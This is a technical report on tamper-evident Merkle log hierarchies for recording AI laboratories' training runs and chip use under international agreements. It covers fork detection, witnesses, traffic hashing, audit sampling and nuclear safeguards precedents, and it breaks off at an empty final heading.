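# Federated and nested log hierarchies for laboratory, national and international AI records

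## Tamper-evident logs, forks and the custodians who keep them

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that grows only at its end and that its keeper cannot alter without leaving a trace. Web browsers have relied on such logs for about a decade to expose false certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity, and software distributors now use them for program releases. In a log hierarchy, the keeper of each log regularly signs a short summary of its contents and enters it in another log kept by other people. Laboratories that train AI models would enter their summaries in a national log, one per country, and the keepers of the national logs would enter theirs in an international log. States that had signed an agreement on AI development could then consult records that no single party could rewrite undetected.

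No one appears to have published a design for a three-level log of AI records. The parts exist in work on transparency logs, digital time-stamping and verifying AI agreements, and the behaviour of the whole system has to be worked out from them.

Suppose a laboratory in state X sends inspectors from rival state Y a list of the training runs it carried out in March. No log can guarantee that the list is true, but cryptography can help the inspectors settle whether state Z, the laboratory's own government and next year's inspectors will all get the same list. A dishonest laboratory could rewrite an old entry after an awkward question, or keep two lists from the start and show them to different readers. A signature alone prevents neither, since the laboratory can sign as many lists as it likes.

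### A four-entry log, built by hand

Cheating becomes harder once the laboratory has committed to a short fingerprint of the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same string. If the laboratory hashed the whole list at once, an inspector would need every entry to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs.

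*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies version 2 of the browsers' certificate logs, describes the construction that most later logs share. As an example, suppose a log has four entries, E1 to E4, which record a delivery of chips, the start of a training run, the end of the run, and a safety test. H denotes the hash function, and a vertical bar denotes joining strings end to end.

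```
             R4
           /    \
         P        Q
        / \      / \
      L1   L2  L3   L4
      |    |   |    |
      E1   E2  E3   E4

L1 = H(0 | E1), and likewise L2, L3, L4
P  = H(1 | L1 | L2)
Q  = H(1 | L3 | L4)
R4 = H(1 | P | Q)
```

The 0 and the 1 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, an entry consisting of L1 followed by L2 would hash to P, and a cheat could pass off half the tree as a single record.

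The root hash, R4, depends on every entry and on their order. If the laboratory changes one figure in E2, L2 changes, which changes P and then R4. To commit to the log's contents at a given moment, the laboratory therefore needs to sign only the log's size and root hash. That signed statement is a checkpoint (also called a signed tree head). *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, from C2SP, a project for shared cryptographic specifications, sets out a format in which the signed text normally has three lines: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with a timestamp, and this version is 112 bytes however long the log is.

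State Y's inspectors hold the checkpoint for four entries, and the laboratory gives them E3. To prove that E3 is in the log, the laboratory also sends two hashes, L4 and P. The inspectors compute L3 from E3, combine it with L4 to get Q, and combine P with Q. If the result matches the R4 in the checkpoint, E3 is in the log. L4 and P form an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log a checkpoint describes. The inspectors have not seen E1, E2 or E4. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

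The inspectors may also hold an older checkpoint, from when the log had three entries. The tree was lopsided then, with L3 joined directly to P:

R3 = H(1 | P | L3)

The laboratory sends a consistency proof, made up of the hashes L3, L4 and P, to show that the newer log only adds to the older one. The inspectors first compute H(1 | P | L3) and compare it with the R3 they already hold. Then they use the same P and L3, together with L4, to compute R4. Because P and L3 go into both calculations, the first three entries must be identical in both logs. If the laboratory had altered E2, it would need the old P to reach R3 and a different P to reach the new root, so no single P would produce both. The proof grows slowly as the log grows. Laurie and colleagues put the upper bound at 21 hashes for a log of a million entries.

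Together, these proofs let any reader who has kept an old checkpoint detect when a laboratory rewrites an earlier entry, because the laboratory can no longer prove that the current log extends that checkpoint.

### What the proofs cannot reveal

Suppose a laboratory keeps two versions of its log, which share entries E1 and E2. E3 records a maintenance shutdown in the version for state Y and the end of a large training run in the version for state Z. Neither version extends the other. This is a fork, also known as a split view or equivocation.

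State Y's inspectors ask for proof that the shutdown is in the log, and they get a valid one. A month later they ask for a consistency proof from their old checkpoint to the new one, and they get that too. State Z has the same experience with its own version. Each proof links an entry to a checkpoint, or a checkpoint to a later one, within a single version, and nothing links state Y's checkpoint to state Z's. Better mathematics would not help, because the laboratory runs both logs exactly as an honest custodian would. Meiklejohn and colleagues make the general point that if readers talk only to the party that runs the log, that party can always keep a separate version for each of them. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for certificate logs and conclude that, until some outside mechanism fills the gap, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, but rival states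 cannot assume that trust.

Once the versions diverge at E3, no consistency proof can connect them, so the laboratory must prevent states Y and Z from comparing checkpoints for as long as the records matter. A single comparison is enough to expose the fork, even ten years later. If the two states hold checkpoints of the same size with different root hashes, both signed by the laboratory, they have complete evidence that any outsider can check. The laboratory's only defence is to claim that somebody stole its signing key. The evidence is slightly weaker if the sizes differ, say four entries and nine. The states must then ask for a consistency proof, which the laboratory cannot supply, and it may blame a technical fault. Anyone who holds all nine entries can settle the matter by computing the root hash of the first four and comparing it with the smaller checkpoint.

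### Comparing checkpoints and using witnesses

Readers of a log can detect forks by comparing what they have received, a practice engineers call gossip. A small working example comes from the Go programming language, whose tools check each downloaded package against a public log called the checksum database. Each user's computer stores the latest checkpoint it has received, and Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets users upload that checkpoint to check whether it fits the log that Source Spotter has downloaded and verified. That log held 50,138,204 entries on 15 February 2026, all of them checked.

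Comparing checkpoints in this way has a poor record at scale. In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no gossip systems in use, and they blamed designs that required changes to the internet's infrastructure or constant communication among many participants. Three inspectorates would have an easier task than a billion browsers, and could exchange checkpoints by courier or read them out over the telephone. But the comparison happens only after each state has relied on the record, and it works only if the states actually carry it out and use a channel that neither the laboratory nor its government controls.

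A witness is a party that checks each new checkpoint against those it has already seen and then adds its own signature. Readers refuse any checkpoint that lacks witness signatures, so the check happens before they rely on it. C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange. When the laboratory's log grows from three entries to four, the laboratory sends the witness the old size, the new checkpoint and the consistency proof between them. The witness verifies the laboratory's signature, confirms that three is the size it last signed for this log, and checks the proof. If the new checkpoint has the same size as the last one, the root hashes must be identical. The witness then stores the new checkpoint, which is the only one it needs to keep for that log, and returns a dated signature. It has to check the old size and store the new checkpoint as one indivisible step, since otherwise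 two simultaneous requests could make it replace a newer checkpoint with an older one.

The laboratory that forked its log gets a witness to sign the four-entry checkpoint for the version with the shutdown, and shows it to state Y. When it submits the four-entry checkpoint for the version with the training run, the witness refuses to sign because the size is the same but the root is different. The witness would also refuse a five-entry checkpoint for the second version, because no consistency proof can link it to the checkpoint already signed. If there are several witnesses, the laboratory could try to get one version signed by some and the other by the rest. Readers therefore have to require enough signatures that any two sets of signers share at least one honest witness. The number required depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest.

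In simulations with a delay of a tenth of a second on each message, Meiklejohn and colleagues got a checkpoint to enough witnesses in under half a second in two settings, and in about three seconds in a harsher one, where a quarter of the witnesses were hostile and the honest ones were online only 90% of the time. The results show that the process needs little computation, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform between governments, because all the participants were processes on a single workstation and governments' witnesses may go offline for political reasons.

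Two gaps remain. A witness's first signature on a log covers no history, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with, so an agreement would need its witnesses in place when the logs begin. A custodian can also hide the newest entries from some readers by giving them an old but genuine checkpoint. Readers can detect this by checking the dates on the witness signatures. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had to add this check to the log in his *Building a Transparent Keyserver* after first publishing its code.

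### Verifier, monitor and witness

"Verifying a log" can mean several different jobs. *Transparency Logs*, an article on the developer site transparency.dev, lists four: checking that an entry is included, that the log has only grown, that everyone sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are sound. It warns that people who have done some of these can easily believe they have done them all. Three kinds of party do these jobs.

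| Party | What it reads | What it keeps | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The entries it relies on, with their proofs | The latest checkpoint it accepted | Whether an entry is in the log that the witnesses signed |
| Monitor | Every entry | A full copy of the log | Whether entries contradict each other or known facts |
| Witness | Checkpoints and consistency proofs, never entries | The latest checkpoint of each log | Whether the log has only grown since its last signature |

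A rival state's inspectorate is a verifier when it relies on a laboratory's record and checks the proofs. A witness cannot judge whether the record is true, because it follows the log without seeing the entries. A state can therefore let a foreign witness follow a secret log.

If a custodian shows everyone the same false entry, only a monitor can catch it, and what a monitor can catch depends on what the entries contain. Anyone can check the Go database for a package version listed with two different hashes, but only a website's owner can tell that a certificate in the website's name is false. A monitor of an AI laboratory's log could notice a training run with a recorded end but no recorded start, or one that used more computation than the declared chips could perform. It could not detect undeclared chips, so an agreement needs on-site inspectors to find those.

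The monitor's role is also the hardest to fill between adversaries. According to transparency.dev, a monitor must download every entry, because the custodian of an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matching ones. A laboratory that accepts a foreign witness may well refuse a foreign monitor. Yet the protection against forks depends on someone who holds the full log. The main security theorem in *Think Global, Act Local* rules out a split view between a reader and an honest party with its own copy of the entries, provided that both consult the same set of witnesses. If only the laboratory and its own government hold full copies, state Y can confirm that the log has a single history but cannot check whether its entries make sense.

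### Three levels of custody

A custodian is whoever runs a log, and the hierarchy for AI records has three levels of them. Each laboratory logs its own activities. Each state runs a national aggregator, a log whose entries are the checkpoints of that country's laboratories. An international body runs the root log, whose entries are the national aggregators' checkpoints. Anchoring means entering one log's checkpoint in another, so that the second log commits to the first. The hierarchy is a chain of anchorings from the laboratories up to the root. In the rival design, cross-anchoring, parties of equal rank enter each other's checkpoints and need no body above them.

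In a small example, three states, X, Y and Z, have four laboratories each, labelled X1 to X4, Y1 to Y4 and Z1 to Z4. The single-root version has 16 logs: twelve for the laboratories, three national aggregators and one root log. Every log issues a checkpoint every ten minutes, whether or not it has new entries, so each log issues 144 checkpoints a day and the whole system issues 2,304.

| Log | Number of logs | New checkpoints entered per log per day | After one year |
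|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory log | 12 | None (it records the laboratory's own activities) | Depends on the laboratory |
| National aggregator | 3 | 576 | 210,240 |
| Root log | 1 | 432 | 157,680 |

These logs are tiny compared with the Go database. After a year, an inclusion proof in a national aggregator or the root log takes at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. At 112 bytes each, the checkpoints from all 16 logs come to about 258 kilobytes a day. C2SP now recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, whose signatures take 2,420 bytes instead of 64. Using it raises the total to nearly 6 megabytes a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes a year, which is still small enough for any foreign ministry to store on a memory stick.

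The ten-minute interval matters more than the storage because the laboratory can change a new entry freely until the next checkpoint covers it. Each level also adds a custodian who could fork a log. Laboratory X1 could show two histories of its own work, state X two versions of its national aggregator, and the international body two versions of the root log.

### Witnessed logs in use in 2025 and 2026

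Witnessing has moved from papers into running systems, though much of the infrastructure is still labelled as being for testing. Sigsum, a log for signed software, has gone furthest in making witnesses part of the proof. According to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*, a proof of logging includes witness signatures, and a quorum rule sets how many each verifier requires. Sigstore, which many open-source projects use to sign their releases, opened a redesigned log for general use in October 2025 and said in *Rekor v2 GA* that witnessing would follow soon. Sigstore's *Releases* lists witnessing as enabled in the version of 10 November 2025.

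The Witness Network, a shared pool of witnesses, now serves logs that join its public list. Valsorda used it in December 2025 for a small directory of encryption keys, whose readers accept a checkpoint if any two of three witnesses have signed it. The three are Google's TrustFabric team, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own firm, which also runs the log. Geomys could therefore sign one version of the log with Mullvad and another with TrustFabric, and neither outsider would see both. An AI agreement should avoid this flaw by excluding from the quorum any witness that answers to the log's custodian. For a national aggregator, that would exclude the state's own agencies.

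Most of the public witnesses are still provisional. According to transparency.dev, TrustFabric runs one for development and one for staging, the final testing stage before production, and is preparing its production witness. The network operator IPng Networks, in *Certificate Transparency*, lists a testing witness, which it promises to support until December 2029, and a staging witness. An earlier effort placed 15 dedicated devices with trusted holders around the world, but transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* acknowledges that the whole network relied on TrustFabric's reputation. A suspicious state would therefore see the 15 devices as close to a single witness.

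The closest example of rivals checking each other's logs is emerging among certificate authorities. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard from the IETF, has each authority log everything it issues. Each certificate combines the authority's signature with signatures from other parties that verify the log operates correctly. Chrome expects the authorities, at least at first, to run mirrors, which are full copies of logs, that every other authority can use. Competitors will thus hold each other's complete records and sign for them. Chrome already asks each participant in the current trial to contribute such a mirror. A similar arrangement among states would be harder to enforce. Certificate authorities comply because Chrome can reject certificates that lack the required signatures, and no one has comparable power over a government that stops signing.

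## What laboratories, states and an international body would each record

A government can compel its own laboratories to keep signing checkpoints, but no one can compel a government to do the same. The levels of the hierarchy would therefore have different roles.

| Log | What it contains | Who writes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory log | Declarations (chip deliveries, training runs, safety tests) and hashes of the data centre's traffic | The laboratory, with a monitoring device supplying the traffic hashes | The home regulator in full; foreign inspectors by sample |
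| National aggregator | Checkpoints of the country's laboratory logs | A state agency | Witnesses, and any state to which the agreement gives access |
| Root log | Checkpoints of the national aggregators | The international body | Every member state |

### Declarations and traffic hashes

A laboratory's declaration, such as an entry that 8,000 chips arrived on 3 March, rests only on the laboratory's word. A record of the data centre's traffic can be stronger evidence, because the other side can help make it.

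*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) describes a design for such records. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway device, which hashes the traffic in batches of a fixed number of packets. Only the hashes go to the foreign verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light and contains no electronics, gives the laboratory a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. The laboratory keeps the traffic in plaintext for as long as the agreement requires.

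Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the laboratory sends the original traffic to a secure facility, which hashes it again and reruns the computation that the laboratory says produced it. The verifier learns whether the results match but does not see the traffic. The laboratory commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare a clean selection. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the secure facility to others.

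With the splitter, rival states do not have to trust each other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip-checking methods that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. In their design, each side relies on its own processors and checks the other side's output.

In the paper's example, a hash covers 150 packets. Two users send prompts, and the answers run to 120 and 70 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), with each token sent in its own packet. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The laboratory has to keep an index of these boundaries so that it can find the right text when the verifier asks about a particular hash.

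Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each in a packet of about 200 bytes. A year of plaintext would fill 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year if the device hashed every packet separately, or 1.3 petabytes if it made one hash for every 150 packets.

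In this design, the verifier keeps the hashes it receives, and there is no hierarchy of logs. If the laboratory also entered the hashes in its own log, states without a fibre link to the building could use the same list. With one hash for every 150 packets, the log would gain about 42 trillion entries a year. An inclusion proof would still need at most 46 hashes, and the checkpoint would stay the same size.

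A hash conceals a text only if nobody can guess the text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialised chip could recover meaningful stretches of fewer than about seven tokens within a month, by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or that more packets be grouped together. Short declarations can be guessed in the same way. In the four-entry log described earlier, the inclusion proof for E3 contains L4, the hash of the safety-test entry. If that entry said only "passed" or "failed", an inspector could hash both words and see which result matches L4. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

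### How many records an auditor must sample

Suppose the laboratory misreports one record in a thousand. A record picked at random is then sound with probability 0.999, and the chance that a series of random picks misses every false record shrinks with each pick. For a false share p and k picks, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^k

p = 0.001, k = 3,200:   1 - 0.999^3200  =  1 - 0.041  =  0.959
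```

Cankaya and colleagues report that 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of exposing misreporting if 0.1% of the records are false. The formula does not include the total number of records, so the same 3,200 challenges are enough for a million records or a trillion. The number does depend on the share of records that are false. For the same 96% chance, an auditor needs 320 challenges if 1% are false, and 32,000 if 0.01% are.

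The more tokens each hash covers, the more work the challenges require. With 150 tokens to a hash, 3,200 challenges cover 480,000 tokens, which one chip would produce in four minutes at the paper's rate of 2,000 tokens a second. The actual work would be somewhat greater because the facility has to rerun whole answers. If each hash covered a minute of the whole data centre's traffic, 3,200 challenges would require repeating 53 hours of its work.

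The formula assumes that the facility recognises a false record every time it examines one. AI computations do not always repeat exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences and may let some false records pass. If it recognised only half of them, the auditor would need 6,400 challenges to reach 96%.

Random sampling works well for bulk traffic but is very likely to miss rare, important entries. If a log of a million entries contains one falsified safety test, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore examine every important declaration, such as safety tests, and sample only the bulk traffic.

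An audit can deter cheating without being certain to detect it, Cankaya argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes the larger system around the device. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it must avoid being caught even once. On this model, the state is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With 3,200 challenges, the chance of exposing 0.1% misreporting is 96%, so the loss needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. With 320 challenges, the chance drops to 27%, and the loss would have to be more than three and a half times the gain.

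None of this has worked at full scale yet. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs empirical testing, though they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

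### A false entry stays false

Each level added to a log hierarchy makes a record harder to change once it has been entered, but does not make it more accurate. If a laboratory received 10,000 chips but entered 8,000, the inclusion proof for that entry would still be valid, later checkpoints would still be consistent, and the national aggregator and root log would both commit to the wrong number.

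In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that a verifier has to establish both the authenticity and the completeness of the information another state hands over. Authentic information is true as far as the sender knows, and information is complete if the sender has withheld nothing the agreement covers. A log helps establish neither when an entry is made, but it fixes the claim and its date, so the laboratory cannot change its account when contrary evidence turns up.

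Contrary evidence is easiest to find when a second party has recorded the same event. The chip manufacturer, perhaps in another country, also knows how many chips it shipped to a laboratory. Nuclear inspectors have long used this kind of check. The model agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires each state to have procedures for identifying and reviewing differences between shippers' and receivers' measurements. If the manufacturer and the laboratory both logged their numbers in the hierarchy, each would have committed to its number before learning that the two disagreed.

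Inspectors can also add up the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities and inspectors rerun part of the declared work to test the registry. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and 54 days on that many chips uses 21 million chip-hours. To rule out a hidden run that large, inspectors would have to account for all but 2.4% of the data centre's capacity, including the hours when chips were idle.

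This sum covers only the chips that the inspectors know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat checking declared uses and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks, and describe six layers of verification that could support both. Three involve hardware: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Hardware evidence is easy to record in a log. Finding a data centre that no log has recorded would depend mostly on the people-based layers, which need little new technology but whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear.

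### The case for a national level

A state can pass a law that requires laboratories to keep a log, punish a laboratory that stops keeping one, and search its premises. An international body normally has no power to order a company to open its records, and laboratories do not sign treaties. In the IAEA's model agreement, the state therefore accepts inspections, which cover all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere.

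The second reason is confidentiality. A home regulator has security-cleared staff and may already know much of what the log contains, so it can read every entry, while foreigners see only checkpoints and the records they are entitled to sample. The IAEA accepts similar limits. Under the model agreement, it may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and a state can require inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design documents on the state's premises.

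Harack and colleagues distinguish indirect verification, in which a domestic body stands between the inspected party and the foreign inspectors, from direct verification, in which there is no intermediary. They don't favor either, but they think inspected states are likely to prefer indirect verification because it lets them shield their most valued secrets, while verifiers are likely to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable.

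A national level also gives the international body one counterpart per country. In the example with three states and twelve laboratories, the root log receives 432 checkpoints a day from three national aggregators instead of 1,728 from twelve laboratories. The storage saved is trivial, but the international body has noticeably less administrative work because one agency per country answers for missing checkpoints, registers new signing keys, and keeps track of laboratories that open, merge or close.

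### How far nuclear inspectors rely on national accounts

Nuclear safeguards have relied on a national level of accounting for half a century. Under the 1972 model, each state must keep a system that accounts for all its nuclear material. The IAEA must make "full use" of that system and avoid duplicating it, but it must also verify the system's findings with its own measurements and observations. For each accounting area, the inspectors report the amount of material unaccounted for over a period, with limits of accuracy. According to an IAEA article, a national organisation was meant to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible.

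Inspectors check on site whether what they find matches the national accounts. In 2024, according to the IAEA (2025), its staff visited more than 1,300 facilities and made more than 3,000 inspections. Accounts can be consistent and still leave things out. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and more information to help them look for undeclared activity.

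Trust in a state's declarations grows as evidence accumulates over years. Once the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce its routine inspections there. The European Union told the IAEA's board in 2026 that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had the necessary agreements in force.

Euratom, the European nuclear community, adds a regional level. Nuclear operators report directly to the European Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene, according to Anne-Friederike Mildenstein in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The Commission employs its own inspectors and must consult a member state only before an inspector's first assignment there. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court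 of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish operators directly. It has done so eight times, issuing seven warnings and, in 1990, placing a German fuel company under administration.

Mildenstein praises the system's independence, but she is a legal officer at the Commission, which runs it. She acknowledges that Euratom does not routinely use measures such as environmental sampling to find undeclared activities, and that its safeguards do not cover material a state has set aside for defence. A comparable exemption in an AI agreement would leave out the military uses that worry rivals most.

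The IAEA inspects the same European facilities, and the two organisations spent years duplicating each other's work. In 1990 each took about 300 samples for its own laboratories, when half the total would have been enough. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, describe the arrangement that replaced this in 1992, under which the two bodies planned inspections jointly, shared instruments and laboratories, and sent one inspector per job instead of two. At one German fuel plant, IAEA inspection effort fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Across the Euratom states in question it fell from about 3,000 to about 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed.

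Even so, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the board in June 1992 that the agency could not accept an arrangement that amounted to delegating its judgement. It had to have all the necessary information and draw its own conclusions. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both IAEA officials, present this as the condition that made the savings possible. The equivalent for AI records would be an international body that leaves the daily work to a national agency but can obtain any laboratory's log and audit it independently.

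### When the state is a suspect

Euratom can be trusted partly because no single government controls it, whereas a national aggregator belongs to the state whose compliance is in question. Cankaya's working draft assumes that the inspected party is, in the worst case, "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". It assumes the same of the verifier, whose government and companies might work together to steal the inspected side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect governments to play a major role in AI development and treat well-resourced states as the main source of attempts to cheat.

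On that assumption, a national level does not help detect false entries or forks. If a laboratory and its government agree on a false entry, the government will simply record the checkpoint that covers it. Fork detection fails too, because it relies on separate custodians and here the two logs are kept by partners working together. In Cankaya's design, the monitoring equipment signs the hashes and sends them directly to the foreign verifier, bypassing any national agency. The laboratory adds a manifest, an index of which hashes correspond to which files, which the draft treats as an untrusted claim to be tested by audit.

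Adding a custodian also gives everyone another party to blame. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a software mistake. A laboratory whose checkpoint is missing from the root log could blame its national agency, and the agency could blame the laboratory. However, a competent agency could find and correct honest mistakes before they became diplomatic incidents. The agreement would need deadlines and a rule for parties that do not respond. Baker and colleagues suggest counting a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors already do.

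Direct reporting to foreign governments becomes unwieldy as the number of states grows. With three states and twelve laboratories in total, every laboratory would send hashes to two foreign governments, for a total of 24 feeds. With ten states of four laboratories each, there would be 360 feeds, compared with 40 if each laboratory reported to a single international body. Harack and colleagues think that such a body is most valuable when three or more states have to run a complicated procedure together, and that some agreements could work without one.

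*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) proposes a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the United States and China, to support an agreement between them. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports on how the chips had been used and check them against inventories and other evidence. If there were signs of a breach, it could ask for managed access, which is an inspection with agreed limits.

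The state provides the legal force in this scheme, and the joint body makes the comparison, which a state under suspicion could not credibly make about itself. Daley does not specify whether the reports would pass through a government agency before reaching the secretariat. If they did, the secretariat would depend on that agency to pass them on unaltered. Otherwise, it would be in a similar position to the European Commission under Euratom and would need the power to demand records. Washington and Beijing have never given that power to a common institution.

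Daley worries more about what the secretariat might learn than about how it gets its records, because even aggregate reports can leak information about a laboratory's work. He wants the inspected side to be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. This supports having an international log that holds more than checkpoints. If the secretariat logged its own audit requests and each time its staff opened a file, the inspected state could check whether the requests were random and whether anyone had gone looking for trade secrets.

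Under Euratom, operators who report to the Commission must also notify their national authorities that they have done so. An AI agreement could likewise have each laboratory send every checkpoint to its national aggregator and to the international body at the same time, which would keep a national level without depending on it. Comparing the copies would expose a state that altered or suppressed an honest laboratory's checkpoint, or a laboratory that gave its own government a different version. It would not expose a laboratory and a government that colluded to send the same false record to both bodies. Detecting that would still require audits, chip counts and people willing to report it.

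## How a laboratory's checkpoint is carried up to an international root log

At 09:04 on 3 March, laboratory X1 starts a training run and appends a record of the start to its own log. Inspectors from other states can rely on that record once the international root log commits to it, which takes two steps. The agency that runs state X's national log adds X1's next checkpoint to that log, and the international body then adds the agency's next checkpoint to the root log, while the record stays at the laboratory.

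### From the laboratory to the national log

The closest thing to a specification for the laboratory's step is an Internet-Draft, *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026). Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the IETF, not standards. The draft describes a log that a company keeps on its own premises, releasing only signed checkpoints. Mih asks the company to append records as it produces them. A laboratory that instead compiled its log at the end of the month could leave out any records it chose, and no later check would reveal the gap.

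At 09:10 X1 signs a checkpoint that covers the new record. In Mih's format, a checkpoint contains the log's size, a commitment to its entries (the root hash, in the running example) and the time of issue. It also repeats the previous checkpoint's size and commitment, and can include a cadence, the longest interval the company will allow between checkpoints. Once X1 has promised a checkpoint every ten minutes, the agency can treat a missing one as a breach at a known time, whereas without the promise it could not tell whether X1 had just been idle.

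X1 sends the agency the checkpoint and a consistency proof. Before entering the checkpoint in the national log, the agency has to confirm five things, the first four of which a witness would also check:

1. The checkpoint names X1, and its signature verifies under X1's registered key.
2. The previous size and root hash match the last checkpoint that the agency itself accepted from X1.
3. The log has not shrunk.
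4. The consistency proof links the old checkpoint to the new one.
5. X1 issued the checkpoint on time.

The agency has to compare against its own copy because a laboratory with a forked log can quote a correct predecessor in each version. If the comparison fails, Mih requires the agency to refuse the checkpoint and treat the failure as evidence that X1 has altered its log, "never as an error to be retried". A refusal kept in the agency's files would not help other states much, so State X's agency could enter the refused checkpoint in the national log, marked as refused, where monitors would find it. Similarly, in the protocol of Meiklejohn and colleagues, a witness can pass the old checkpoint, the new one and the failed proof to an auditor.

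Changing the signing key requires an extra message to the agency. Mih has the company append an entry, produced under the old key, that names the new key before it signs any checkpoints with the new key. The agency sees checkpoints but not entries, so X1 would have to send it that entry with an inclusion proof.

The agency should also enter the checkpoints in a fixed order. Cutter and Hurst, in *Global Consistency for AKD*, propose such a rule for the directory of encryption keys behind WhatsApp. Each new version of the directory has a root hash, and the operator must put the Nth root hash at the Nth position in a witnessed log. State X's agency could enter the checkpoints of X1, X2, X3 and X4 in that order every ten minutes. If the logs opened on 1 January, X1's checkpoint for 09:10 on 3 March would be entry 35,353, and anyone could work out that number in advance. If X1 sent nothing, the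 agency would have to fill its place with an entry recording the gap. The calculation would also have to change whenever a laboratory opened or closed.

### From the national log to the root log

At 09:20 the agency signs a checkpoint of the national log, which now contains X1's checkpoint. The international body makes the same five checks on the agency's checkpoint before entering it in the root log. Because the order is fixed, the body can make a sixth check, that the national log has grown by exactly four entries. Any other number would mean that the agency had left out a laboratory or entered one twice. The body cannot repeat the agency's checks on X1 unless the agreement also gives it the laboratories' checkpoints, so the procedure so far does not settle which custodians have to be honest.

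At the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured on a workstation, the international body would need less than a tenth of a second of computing to check a day's 432 national checkpoints. Verifying a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds for a log of 67 million entries, 30 of them new, when the checker had kept a few hashes from the previous round. Verifying a signature took 184 microseconds.

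The rules for admission should also be on record. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general procedure for logs of signed statements. The log's operator authenticates the sender, verifies the signature, applies its registration policy, records the statement and returns a receipt. The operator must also log the policy and apply the most recently logged version. If the five checks were state X's registration policy, the state could not relax one without either recording the change or breaking its own published policy.

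### The receipts that come back

A receipt is an inclusion proof together with the signed checkpoint it leads to. At 09:30 the international body signs a root checkpoint that covers state X's checkpoint, collects the witnesses' signatures on it and sends the agency a receipt. The agency adds the hashes that connect X1's checkpoint to the national root hash and passes the bundle to laboratory X1. X1 adds the hashes that connect the training record to its own root hash, and can then prove to a third party that the record is in the hierarchy.

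Everyone has to receive the same signed text. TrustFabric's *Checkpoint format* (2025) allows several witnesses' signatures to sit on one copy of a checkpoint, so that a reader fetches one file instead of one per witness, but this works only if every witness signed identical text. If X1 stamped each copy with the time it was requested, two witnesses would be unlikely to hold the same text. X1 can avoid this by signing once every ten minutes and giving that one text to everyone. The international body could then also compare a checkpoint it received directly from X1, byte for byte, with the one in the national log. The signed text should also name the log, because two laboratories with empty logs would otherwise produce identical text.

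### The combined proof

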